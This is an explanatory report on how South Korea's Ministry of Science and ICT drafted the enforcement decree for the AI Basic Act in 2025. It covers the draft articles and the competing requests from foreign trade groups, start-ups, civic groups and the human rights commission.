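# Industry and civil-society consultation on the enforcement decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act

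## The AI Basic Act, the drafting task force and the draft decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework law that combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies that build and sell AI. The National Assembly passed it with bipartisan support on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It was the world's second general AI law, after the European Union's AI Act. Jeon (2025), in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act*, counted nearly 19 legislative proposals behind the Korean act.

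The AI Basic Act, as it stood in January 2025, did not specify how to label an AI-generated picture, how large a model had to be before the safety duties applied, or how to tell whether a product counted as high-risk. Lawmakers left these details to an enforcement decree, a binding presidential decree that fills in what an Act delegates to the government. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) spent 2025 drafting the decree and consulting companies, experts and civic groups about it.

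### What the Act regulates

The duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers developers and service providers. An AI developer builds AI and provides it to others. An AI service provider offers products or services that run on a developer's AI. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer Lee (2026) gives the example of an online shop that becomes a service provider by connecting an outside company's language model to its customer-service chatbot. A firm is not a service provider just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

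Users are the people or organisations to whom an operator supplies the AI, and affected persons are those whose life, safety or rights the AI significantly affects, whether or not they use it. When a company screens applicants with an AI hiring tool, the company is the user and the applicants are affected persons.

Under the transparency rules in Article 31 of the Act, operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. If the output is sound, images or video that people could mistake for reality (which the ministry calls a deepfake), the notice or label must be clearly recognisable to users.

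Article 32 sets safety duties for high-performance AI, meaning systems whose training took a very large amount of computation. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be ready to handle accidents. The Act left the computation threshold to be set by the decree.

The Act classifies AI as high-impact according to its use, regardless of the model's size. It names ten areas: energy supply, drinking water, health care systems, medical devices, nuclear facilities, criminal investigation, decisions that materially affect people's rights (such as hiring and credit screening), transport, public services, and the assessment of school pupils. A presidential decree may add "other areas" with a significant impact on life, safety and basic rights, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the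 Development of Artificial Intelligence*). To count as high-impact, a system used in any of these areas must also be likely to affect life, safety or fundamental rights significantly. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all of this.

The penalties are small. Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won, a little over 20,000 US dollars. An operator can be fined for failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, or ignoring a corrective order.

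### Decree, notices and guidelines

MSIT was drafting a presidential decree, notices and guidelines at the same time, and the three differ in force. A presidential decree is law, and the ministry cannot issue it alone. Article 89 of the constitution requires the Cabinet to deliberate on draft decrees, as it does on draft Acts, according to the government's manual of legislative procedure, the Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026). Notices rank below the decree. MSIT can issue them itself to set detailed standards where the Act or the decree delegates that authority. Guidelines explain how to comply.

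How easily a rule can be changed therefore depends on where the drafters put it. For the safety duties, for example, MSIT put the computing threshold in the decree, two further conditions for counting as high-performance AI in a notice, and the method for adding up the computation in a guideline.

Jeong Wonjun, who heads the AI legislation team at the Korea Legislation Research Institute, argued in August 2025 that the criteria for high-impact AI should be set in legislation and not only in guidelines, because they largely determine whether the Act applies to a business at all. No one outside the process had seen a draft at that point. The drafts partly met this demand. The decree lists the factors to weigh, but the tests that would decide most real cases are in a guideline.

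### The drafting task force

MSIT promised in its work plan of 13 January 2025 to have the subordinate rules ready within the first half of the year, Asia Business Daily (2025) reported. On 15 January, the morning after the Cabinet approved the Act, the ministry announced a drafting task force (하위법령 정비단) to write them. According to MLex's *South Korea AI law to take effect in January 2026* (2025), the task force was to have six teams, which could start as early as that day. They were to draft one enforcement decree, one notice on the safety duties, and four guidelines on the criteria for high-impact AI with examples, the responsibilities of high-impact operators, impact assessment, and transparency. MSIT wanted drafts out for public consultation by the end of June.

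On 1 April, Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* quoted a government-relations executive at a Korean technology company, who complained that a single official in the ministry's AI policy division was writing the decree with a lawyer's help. The same article put the ministry's total AI policy staff at 45. The executive is anonymous and had an interest in the outcome, so the remark is weak evidence of how the drafting was organised. It also doesn't rule out a large advisory body, since one official could write the text while others advised. Within a week, MSIT reported that a first draft of the subordinate rules had been ready in March and that it would gather opinions in April, as Shin & Kim's *과기정통부 국정 핵심과제 3차 국민보고 관련 시사점* (2025) records.

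In September, a ministry official told Asia Business Daily that the task force consisted of more than 80 private-sector experts and had collected opinions through 74 meetings (*AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). That is about two meetings a week from mid-January to early September, or roughly a dozen for each of the six teams if they shared the meetings evenly.

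It is much harder to establish who the 80 were, because no full membership list appears to be public and the ministry's figures do not include team leaders' names or a breakdown by sector. "Private-sector" probably translates the Korean 민간, which covers anyone outside government, so the 80 could include professors, lawyers and members of civic groups as well as company staff.

The number of meetings is similarly hard to interpret. In *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee described the rules as incorporating feedback from industry and civic groups through more than 70 consultations. These are very likely the same meetings, described more generously. The total does not distinguish sessions of a single drafting team from hearings for outside groups. Civic groups later complained about their place in the drafting, and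 neither number resolves that complaint.

MSIT was more open about a later group. In 2026, after the Act had taken effect, it set up a research group with more than 40 experts to study improvements to the law. Digital Today reported that the experts had been recommended by academic organisations, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body.

### From the missed June target to the legislative notice

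No draft had appeared by the end of June. On 8 August the Korea Legislation Research Institute and others held a seminar on the Act at the National Assembly, where Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung told reporters that the rules were "almost complete". Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT* attributed the delay to "internal coordination and other reasons". The list of documents had meanwhile grown to one decree, two notices and five guidelines, because operators' responsibilities now had a notice as well as a guideline, and safety had a guideline as well as a notice.

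At the same seminar, Jeong made the point about high-impact criteria and also asked for the decree to clarify how transparency duties are divided between developers and users. Park Sunmin, an executive director at Google Korea, said that even if the details came out in August, companies would have only four months left, while cloud businesses were saying they needed at least a year to deal with contracts and compliance.

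MSIT presented the draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September rather than in August, four and a half months before the Act took effect. The draft had 32 main articles and two supplementary ones. The ministry released the two draft notices and five draft guidelines on 17 September and opened a public survey on the whole package. It also planned explanatory sessions for ministries and stakeholders between the second and fourth weeks of September.

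MSIT then began the formal stage, a legislative notice (입법예고), in which a Korean ministry publishes a draft and anyone may comment on it. The ministry had planned to start in October but started on 12 November. The notice ran for 40 days, to 22 December, and people could comment by email or post. That left the ministry exactly one month before the Act took effect to read the comments, settle the text and take it through the Cabinet.

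People could also send opinions on the decree, the notices and the guidelines to the National Information Society Agency, a public body that hosted the drafts on its website, until 21 January 2026. This deadline made sense for the notices and guidelines, which MSIT could keep revising. Opinions on the decree sent in the last weeks are unlikely to have had much effect, because the President signed it on the day the channel closed, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree* (2025).

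### The November draft

The Ministry of Science and ICT said it would put promotion before regulation and keep rules to the necessary minimum. Much of the draft therefore covers subsidies, training data, AI clusters and support institutions. The disputes were about a few articles near the end, which the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises one by one.

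Article 22 covers notice and labelling. Operators may give the advance notice in terms of service, in a manual or on the screen. They may label generative output visibly or in a form that only machines can read, but a machine-readable label must come with some notice that people can perceive. For deepfakes, operators must consider users' age and physical condition when choosing how to inform them. Operators need not give notice or label output where the use of AI is obvious or where they use the system only for internal work, and MSIT may add exceptions by ministerial notice.

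Article 23 sets the threshold for high-performance AI at a total of 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that make up training, over the whole of training. Several documents, including an English version of the ministry's own press release, mistakenly give the figure as operations "per second", which is a measure of speed. A computing cluster that sustains 10^20 operations per second would reach the threshold in about twelve days. A slower cluster would take longer, but the duty would still apply once it reached the same total.

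MSIT pointed to California, whose law on frontier AI uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the draft notice on safety, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced AI technology of its time and poses a risk of broad and grave effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore train a model above the threshold and still argue that the duties do not apply.

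Articles 24 and 25 concern high-impact AI. Under Article 24, whether a system qualifies depends on its area of use, its effect on fundamental rights, the severity and possible frequency of harm, and the particular features of the sector. The draft guideline turned these factors into three steps. The operator checks whether the system works in one of the Act's ten areas, then combines the probability of harm with its severity, and then assesses how much the system raises the risk above what existed without it. The last step could exclude many products from the category, because many AI tools replace human procedures that were already risky.

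An operator who remains unsure can ask MSIT for confirmation under Article 25. The ministry has 30 days to answer and may extend the period once by another 30, giving its reasons in writing.

Article 26 requires operators of high-impact AI to document their risk management plan, their plan for explaining results, their measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. They must post this on their website, leaving out trade secrets, and keep the records for five years.

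Article 26(5) is one of two provisions in the article that treat an operator as having complied. It applies where the operator has already taken the same or similar measures under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, so a maker of medical software does not have to do the same work for two authorities. MSIT arrived at the provision after consulting the regulators for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data.

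The other provision applies to a service provider that receives a system from a developer and makes no major change to its functions. MSIT's summary places this rule in Article 26(2), while the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, quotes it as Article 26(3) (BSA, 2025). If the developer has "wholly or partly" carried out the measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, the service provider counts as having taken the measures that Article 34(1) of the Act requires. But Article 34(1) also requires human oversight and documentation. Read literally, partial work by the developer on three duties would satisfy all five for the service provider. The draft guideline described a more modest aim, to save service providers from repeating some of the duties. It also limited the rule's reach by treating a company that builds a general-purpose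 model into its own high-impact system as having changed the model significantly and taken on the developer's role.

Under Article 27, an impact assessment must identify the groups affected and the rights at stake, describe the possible harm and how the system is used, choose measures for the evaluation, and set out how to prevent or compensate harm and what to improve. MSIT gives the example of a hiring tool whose results a company's recruiters consult for reference. The affected group is job seekers, the right is equality, and the harm is gender discrimination. These requirements deal directly with affected persons, but they fall under the weakest of the duties, since the Act only requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to carry out an assessment.

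Article 28 settles which foreign operators need a domestic representative. An operator without an address or office in Korea must appoint one if any of four conditions holds:

- its total sales in the previous year were at least 1 trillion won, which Jeon converts to about 750 million US dollars;
- its sales from AI services were at least 10 billion won;
- it had at least a million users in Korea on an average day;
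- MSIT has asked it to submit data because of an incident involving its AI service.

Article 31 of the draft decree, not to be confused with the Act's transparency article, limited investigations. The Act lets MSIT demand documents and send officials into a company's premises when it finds or suspects a breach of the labelling, safety or high-impact duties. An investigation may lead to a corrective order, and an operator is fined only if it ignores that order. The investigation is therefore the first real consequence of breaching most of the Act's substantive duties. The draft allowed, but did not require, the ministry to decline to investigate when it already had enough evidence, or when a complainant was acting for private gain, to obstruct officials or for some other improper purpose.

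### What changed between September and November

MSIT said it had reviewed the opinions gathered since September and reflected them in the November text, but there were few changes. The computing threshold, the labelling exceptions, and the sales and user figures for domestic representatives stayed the same.

The clearest revision is in Article 22(2), which BSA printed in both versions side by side. The September text allowed operators to label generative output in a format that either humans or machines could read, so an invisible watermark or metadata alone would have been enough. The November text still allowed machine-readable labels, but operators who used them also had to tell people at least once, by written notice, voice or similar means, that generative AI produced the output.

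The rewritten paragraph tightened the labelling rule for ordinary AI output but relaxed it for deepfakes. Where an operator already gives the clear notice or label that the Act requires for deepfakes, the ordinary labelling rule no longer applies, which removes a possible double obligation. MSIT did not say in its announcement who had asked for either change. BSA, which had also filed comments in October, asked the ministry to restore the September wording. This was the only November amendment it asked the ministry to withdraw.

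Enforcement policy also changed. In September MSIT promised a grace period during which it would respond to violations with guidance and corrective orders before imposing fines, but it did not say how long the period would last. In November it committed to at least a year, a support centre to answer companies' questions, and money towards the cost of confirmation, certification and impact assessments. It was still collecting opinions on the exact length of the grace period and how it would work.

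## What industry asked for

Industry had asked for a grace period long before MSIT offered one. At a National Assembly hearing on AI on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, said that the Act's promotional provisions should come first and that the regulatory ones needed about two to three years' grace. The association represents online platforms such as Naver and Kakao. Park argued that Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect and that starting with the regulation could burden the whole industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

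Park said high-impact AI was so hard to define that a more detailed definition in subordinate rules could leave companies unable to respond quickly as the technology changed. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who also testified, thought the problem was vague terms such as "significant impact". Park wanted the decree to provide exemptions from labelling, because the Act left little room for them. Park also asked the ministry to be careful with its investigative powers. Article 40 of the Act allows officials to inspect a company's premises after a mere complaint, and companies feared false reports from competitors.

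Park also had a worry specific to Korean platforms, which concerned the Fair Trade Commission's planned platform rules rather than the decree. If Naver's AI drew its answers from Naver's own blogs and maps, that might count under those rules as Naver favouring its own services.

OpenAI, Google and BSA met MSIT in 2025 and asked for flexibility on the definition of high-impact AI and on operators' liability, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea faces industry pushback on AI Basic Act*. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration called the Act a potential regulatory challenge for American firms and encouraged them to send comments to MSIT.

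The foreign trade associations published their filings in full, but comparable filings from Korean companies, chambers of commerce or the creative industries are hard to find. The written record therefore makes foreign firms' requests look more precise, and perhaps more important, than those of Korean firms.

### How BSA's requests changed

BSA wrote to MSIT about the decree three times. BSA's *한국 인공지능 기본법 의견서* (2025), dated 21 March, came before a draft was available. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안) 의견서* (2025), dated 2 October, responded to the September package. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025) followed on 22 December, the last day of the legislative notice period.

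| Subject | March | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Define it by use, not by sector | Apply the duties to systems, not models | As in October |
| Developers and service providers | Give each its own duties | Delete the rule that treats some service providers as compliant | As in October |
| Safety duties | Set a suitably high computing threshold | Drop the threshold; apply the duties to models | As in October, plus a way to show that a model is not dangerous |
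| Safety reports to MSIT | Only when MSIT investigates actual harm | As in March | No request |
| Outside testing and certification | Do not require it | As in March | No request |
| Labelling | Follow international standards; no compulsory visible watermark | Exempt minor edits | Exempt minor edits; restore the September text; make publishers responsible for deepfake notices |
| Domestic representative | Only for foreign service providers with high-impact AI and real operations in Korea | Count only sales to Korean users; no liability for the representative | As in October |
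| Investigations | Clear evidence and a court order | Reasonable grounds; court approval for inspections | As in October |
| Timing | No request | No request | Suspend Articles 31 to 36 of the Act |

BSA dropped some of its March requests because the September package largely met them. It praised the package's detail on high-impact AI and on the division of duties, and welcomed the guideline's position that the transparency duties fall on whoever supplies the final product to users. BSA gave no reason for dropping its request on outside certification, but the Act only requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain it.

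### Who should carry the duties

BSA argues for separate duties because developers and service providers know different things about a system. A developer knows the training data, the system's limits and its intended uses, while a service provider sees how the system behaves in practice and whom it affects. However, a footnote in the March filing assigns explanation, user protection and human oversight to developers. This is probably a drafting or translation error, because the footnote's stated reason concerns how a system is customised and deployed, and because BSA wrote in October that only service providers could ensure human oversight.

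The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a Washington trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, sent MSIT rewritten articles in October. Under these, service providers would be responsible for notices and labels, risk management and impact assessments, while developers would only have to make reasonable efforts to supply information. CCIA argued that developers, especially those abroad, often cannot see how their customers adapt and present a model.

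That argument is good for notices, which depend on what appears on the screen. It is weaker for faults that arise in training, because a service provider cannot inspect them and would depend on the developer's "reasonable efforts". Many Korean start-ups build on other companies' models, so they would take on much of the work that CCIA's members wanted to shed.

CCIA also wanted the decree to define a "user" as the person who ultimately receives the finished product, which would exclude companies that build AI into their own services. It argued that the law could otherwise assign responsibilities to the wrong company. Civic groups were worried about a different gap, concerning organisations that use AI on other people.

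The two associations disagreed about the rule that treats a service provider as compliant when the developer has done some of the work and the provider makes no major change. BSA wanted it deleted. It pointed out that service providers nearly always configure or fine-tune a system, and that the draft did not say how much fine-tuning amounted to a major change. The rule could also release providers from human oversight and record-keeping, which a developer cannot do for them. CCIA kept the rule in its rewritten article, directly below a paragraph giving service providers the main responsibility. BSA has the stronger argument, since nobody else would do the oversight and record-keeping if providers were released from them.

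### Which systems count as high-impact

In March, BSA gave the example of a spam filter in a hospital, which it feared would count as high-impact merely because of the sector. It proposed concentrating on systems that decide whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance. The spam filter was unlikely to qualify, because the Act also requires a significant effect, but companies had no test for cases between the filter and those systems.

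After seeing the guidelines, BSA narrowed the request to a distinction between models and systems. It wanted high-impact duties attached to the system, because one language model can run both a translation app and a tool that screens job applicants, and in its view only the screening tool should bring those duties. It wanted safety duties attached to the model, which it described as the base technology that can go into hundreds of systems. The two requests are consistent because the safety duties concern the underlying technology and the high-impact duties concern its use.

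CCIA was more concerned with how long a company waits after asking MSIT whether its system is high-impact. The answer can take 60 days, and a company that disputes it has ten days to request a second review, which can bring the total to about 90. CCIA suggested a faster procedure, perhaps 15 days, for services that are clearly not high-impact, or protection from liability for a company that launches on a reasonable judgement before MSIT replies. Its proposed text included both.

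The fast procedure has a practical problem, because MSIT would have to decide that a service was clearly harmless before fast-tracking it. Protection from liability would solve the company's problem but leave affected persons without any of the high-impact safeguards while MSIT was deciding.

For impact assessments, CCIA asked MSIT to accept work a company had already done under recognised international frameworks, if it was substantially equivalent. This would avoid duplication, but a foreign assessment of a hiring tool would still have to cover Korean applicants and how Korean employers use the tool.

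### The computing threshold

In March, BSA objected to a low computing threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, but not to having a threshold at all. It also wanted the safety duties to apply only to truly high-impact systems. MSIT's higher threshold and grave-risk condition gave BSA much of what it had asked for. In October, BSA asked the ministry to move away from computing thresholds altogether.

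BSA argued that training computation does not track risk and that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. It also wrote that the approach assumes large models are automatically high-impact. The draft did not assume this, because a system also had to meet two further conditions, which BSA quotes in its own filing.

CCIA admitted that the safety duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily. But it objected that they would apply to American companies and not to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, because its developer had used less computation. CCIA suggested that this could conflict with Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its trade agreement with the United States.

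The DeepSeek example shows that a computing threshold can miss a capable model. It gives weaker support to the claim of discrimination, because the capability test that CCIA preferred would presumably cover the leading American models too. CCIA asked that, if the threshold stayed, MSIT apply it only to base models, exclude fine-tuned versions, put all three criteria in the decree and review the figure regularly. CCIA argued that applying the threshold to whole systems would force developers to repeat risk assessments for products built on the same model.

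*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes the fullest case against the threshold. ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. It argued that computation measures the resources a developer spends, not what happens when people use the model. It said a threshold that captures large language models may miss powerful vision models, and that fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact with little extra computation. ITIF wanted Korea's AI safety institute to test models after release, record failures and publish the results.

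A developer can calculate a model's training computation before launch, so a threshold based on it is useful for deciding which models to examine early. Testing after release could follow and would reveal problems that training computation can't predict, but it starts only once people are already exposed.

ITIF similarly argued that a company can complete every plan and report required by the high-impact duties without making its product any safer or fairer, so ministries should set measurable results for AI in their sectors. The objection to paperwork is reasonable, but ITIF also warned that regulators might lack the expertise to test the underlying systems, and its proposal would require more of that expertise than checking documents does.

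MSIT lacked the power to do most of this, because ITIF's main proposals required amendments to the Act. One proposal, which start-ups had little reason to welcome, would have ended the Act's priority for small firms in state support, on the grounds that larger companies make most of the investment.

### Labels, disclosure and inspections

BSA objected early on that visible watermarks spoil content and are easy to remove. It preferred C2PA, an international standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and edits. The September guideline accepted invisible marks and named C2PA as one way to comply, so BSA turned to seeking an exception for minor edits, such as when AI adjusts brightness, removes background noise, blurs a number plate or adds subtitles to a press conference. It pointed to a similar exception to labelling in the EU's AI Act.

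In December BSA objected to the new requirement to notify people at least once when the label is machine-readable. It called this duplication and warned that constant notices would tire users. But a single notice is a light burden, and metadata is of little use to someone without the software to read it. BSA's stronger objection was that "at least once" is unclear for a continuous conversation, because the draft did not specify whether it meant once per user, per session or per output.

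BSA's other new request, a more radical one, was that the deepfake duty apply only to published material and fall on whoever publishes it. The publisher knows the context best, but Article 31 places the duty on AI business operators, and an ordinary person who posts a fake video is not one. The change would have removed the duty from AI companies without clearly giving it to anyone else the Act covers.

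CCIA asked for one clear mark to satisfy both the general labelling rule and the deepfake rule. The November draft removed the duplicate requirement in much the same way. CCIA also wanted Korea to recognise compliance with comparable foreign rules.

On disclosure, CCIA argued that the Act requires operators to manage risks and keep records, not to post summaries on a website. This is a serious point about the legal limits of a decree. CCIA's proposed remedy was very broad, though. Companies would publish "where appropriate" and could withhold personal data, security details and "commercially sensitive operational information" as well as trade secrets. Most of a risk management plan could be classed as commercially sensitive operational information.

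### The start-up survey

Start-ups complained mainly about being unprepared. On 3 December Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups, published a survey of 101 AI start-ups. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reported that 98% of them, all but two, had "not established a response system". At a National Assembly event on 6 January 2026, the survey was cited as evidence that only 2% of companies were prepared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*.

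Those claims differ because a start-up may have read the law and planned a label for its chatbot without having anything it would call a response system. For many start-ups, a notice and a label would be most of what the law requires. The figure also does not separate firms with high-impact products from firms with hardly any duties.

For an earlier report on government AI policy, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups online from 10 to 19 September. The sample size is the same in both reports, so they may draw on the same survey. If they do, most of the companies answered before MSIT released the draft guidelines on 17 September, and the 98% figure is weak evidence of how ready they were in December.

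### Delay or more detail

By December, BSA's first request was to delay the rules themselves, not just the fines. MSIT maintained that a grace period on fines would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules. BSA replied that companies would still have to comply from 22 January and that MSIT could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders. Companies could lose confidential information or suffer damage to their reputations even if they were never fined.

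BSA was right about the law, but the practical burden is more debatable. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, took the opposite view of the September draft, and the maximum fine is trivial for most of BSA's members. MSIT also could not have granted BSA's request in the decree, because only the National Assembly can suspend duties that an Act imposes. In a separate filing on 15 October, BSA (2025) had asked for an amendment to do this. CCIA's request was easier to meet. It asked for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months, and preferably a year.

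The argument from uncertainty combined two problems that needed different solutions. The first was that the rules were late. CCIA pointed to some 400 pages of guidelines that would not be final before December, and a company cannot redesign a product around unfinished rules. This justifies a fixed preparation period starting when the text is final, perhaps the year that cloud businesses had said they needed.

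The second problem was vagueness, which a delay would not fix. Industry and its advisers disagreed about the remedy. One view in an August 2025 debate, covered by DigiTimes, was that the rules should define clearly who is regulated but leave some ambiguity in the duties, since too much detail could itself become overregulation. That seems sensible, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it before it spends money on compliance, but it can accept some latitude in how it writes a risk plan. A Hanyang University professor pointed out that one product can be high-impact, high-performance and generative at once, and so carry three sets of duties, a problem that more detail would not solve.

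Neither problem explains why the delay should last two or three years. Park argued for a delay that long so that Korea would not go first and could learn from others. That argument gained some support when the European Commission proposed postponing its own high-risk rules. BSA cited the proposal in December, and the EU adopted the postponement in July 2026. But while Korea waits, job applicants and patients go without the Act's safeguards.

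Requests for delay continued after the Act took effect. In August 2026, BSA (2026) urged MSIT to hold back the notice on the safety duties until a review of the Act had finished, because companies might otherwise prepare for rules that would soon change. In the same filing, it asked for clearer definitions of the notice's key terms.

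## What civil society and the human rights commission asked for

Civic groups already thought the Act too weak and wanted the decree to correct its weaknesses. In March 2025 Jinbonet, a Korean digital rights organisation, criticised the Act in a report with the Association for Progressive Communications (2025). It objected that the Act banned no AI systems, defined high-impact AI narrowly, set low penalties, gave people affected by AI too few rights and remedies, and exempted AI for defence and national security. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, Yang (2025) likewise found that the Act drew on both European and American approaches but leaned towards promoting industry.

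The Act lets the government add high-impact areas by decree, but only the National Assembly can ban a type of AI or raise the maximum fine.

### Seats in the drafting

In early April 2025, when MSIT already had a first draft, a group of civil society organisations publicised a joint submission to the ministry. They asked it to widen the range of high-impact AI, prepare more safeguards, and let people they had recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025).

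There appears to be no public record that MSIT admitted any of the people the groups recommended. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported that the ministry presented the draft decree in November as reflecting the opinions of civic groups as well as industry. That could be true even if the groups only sent comments from outside.

Jang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, later said that the law-making led by MSIT had excluded civil society (the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*). Jang is a party to the dispute and was speaking about the whole process, so this doesn't settle who sat on the task force. The human rights commission's December request is better evidence. It asked that human rights experts be able to help write the guidelines, which would be odd if they already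 had a substantial role. The groups probably had no seats of their own in 2025, although one or two of their candidates could have been among the 80 experts, whom MSIT never fully named.

### Who answers to a rejected applicant

A hiring tool illustrates the groups' main objection. Suppose one company builds a general-purpose language model, and a second company turns it into a service that scores job applications. An employer buys the service and rejects an applicant who gets a low score.

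Whether the service counts as high-impact depends on what it does. In an August 2026 column, the lawyer Lee explains that a tool that corrects typing errors in CVs only assists the recruiter, while one that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who is rejected. Lee adds that a recruiter's signature is unlikely to change this if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. If the service is high-impact, the November draft assigns duties roughly as follows.

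| Party | Legal position | Duties in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | AI developer | Few high-impact duties, because the service company takes on the developer's role when it builds the model into a hiring system |
| Service company | AI service provider | Tell the employer that the product uses high-impact AI; manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records; try to assess the effect on job seekers |
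| Employer | User | None |
| Applicant | Affected person | None, and nobody owes the applicant a notice or an explanation |

The duty to protect "users" therefore protects the employer. The applicant could read the summary that the service company must post on its website, but that summary would describe the system in general, not explain the score. The applicant may not know which website to check, since the employer does not have to disclose that it used AI.

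Jang called this the Act's biggest problem in a 5 January 2026 interview, Kim Seong-Yi's *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026). In her main example, a global company such as Microsoft develops a model, a Korean company such as KT adapts it for the local market, and a hospital uses the product. Legal responsibility stops at KT, so a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. Jang said the reasoning behind this was that users have merely taken the technology and used it.

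She also cited a real hiring case in which a public institution, when asked why it had rejected an applicant, replied only that it had bought the software from another company, which had given the applicant a B grade. Jang described a similar problem in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, involving a "level 2 rating" that neither the employer nor the applicant could explain.

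These cases show why duties on the service company alone are not enough, though they are too short and anonymous to show how common the problem is. The service company may know how its software calculates a score, but the employer knows how much weight it gave the score and what else it considered. BSA had argued that duties should follow what each company knows, and by that reasoning the employer should have some duties too. CCIA's proposal to define "user" as whoever ultimately receives the finished product would not have helped the applicant, because the employer receives it.

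The groups prefer the term "affected person" to "victim" because a victim usually has to prove that a particular system caused the harm, which is very difficult when a company or the state holds the records. Jang cited a Justice Ministry project that used about 170 million immigration records to train AI. The people who challenged it had to show that their own data was included, but the state refused to confirm this. The Constitutional Court later dismissed the case because the project had already ended.

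Jang listed the rights an affected person would have before any harm occurs: to know that a system is being used on them, to receive an explanation and object, and to refuse. She acknowledged that it's still unclear how an individual right of refusal would work for systems whose effects are collective.

Jang credited civil society groups with getting "affected person" into the Act's definitions and basic principles, and with its provision on impact assessments. The principles recognise that affected persons should be able to receive explanations, but the Act does not set out how they can get them or challenge a decision. The groups wanted the decree to add these procedures.

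### The ministry's answer on employers and hospitals

MSIT generally responded to such demands by saying that it had kept regulation to the necessary minimum and avoided duplicating other laws. It also could not legally use a decree to classify every employer and hospital as an AI business operator.

This answers the demand for duties on employers, but not the rest of the objection. MSIT could probably have used the decree to specify more of what the service company's explanation plan must contain, for example by requiring the company to give employers an explanation of each score that they could pass on to applicants. Employers could still have withheld the explanation, but they could no longer have replied that they knew only the grade.

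Existing law also gives the applicant some protection. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it (law firm Hwawoo, 2024, *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고*). People can exercise this right against the organisation that processes their personal data, which in hiring would normally include the employer.

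Article 37-2 applies only to "fully" automated decisions. In MSIT's example for impact assessments, recruiters consult the hiring tool's results for reference. If they weigh those results themselves, the decision is not fully automated and the applicant probably cannot use Article 37-2. The sectoral rules that the draft decree recognises don't close this gap either, since none of the regulators MSIT listed as consulted is responsible for employment.

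Jang contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, under which organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties to explain and to keep documents. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules. She argued that Korea mainly needs separate laws for fields such as health care and employment, rather than a better decree, because a framework act regulates very little and MSIT's main job is to promote industry. Her model was the EU's directive on platform work, which gives workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms and covers decisions that are not fully automated.

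Kang Jiwon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee with no obvious stake in the campaign, made a similar criticism almost ten months after the Act took effect. Kang said it was still unclear who had which duties, and that there were too few procedures for helping people harmed when an AI system acts on its own (Kim Dongwon, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

### "Virtually non-existent" regulation

When MSIT published the draft decree in November, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Sangeun Lee, 2025). Critics objected to the lack of duties for hospitals, employers and banks, the short list of high-impact areas, and the delay in fines.

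MSIT added nothing to the Act's ten high-impact areas. As an example of what this left out, Sangeun Lee cited robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel deployed at its Dangjin plant in August 2025, and that critics saw as a way to monitor workers. The robots were unlikely to count as high-impact because, under the decree and guidelines, surveillance technology generally fell outside the category if it posed no direct danger to life or physical safety.

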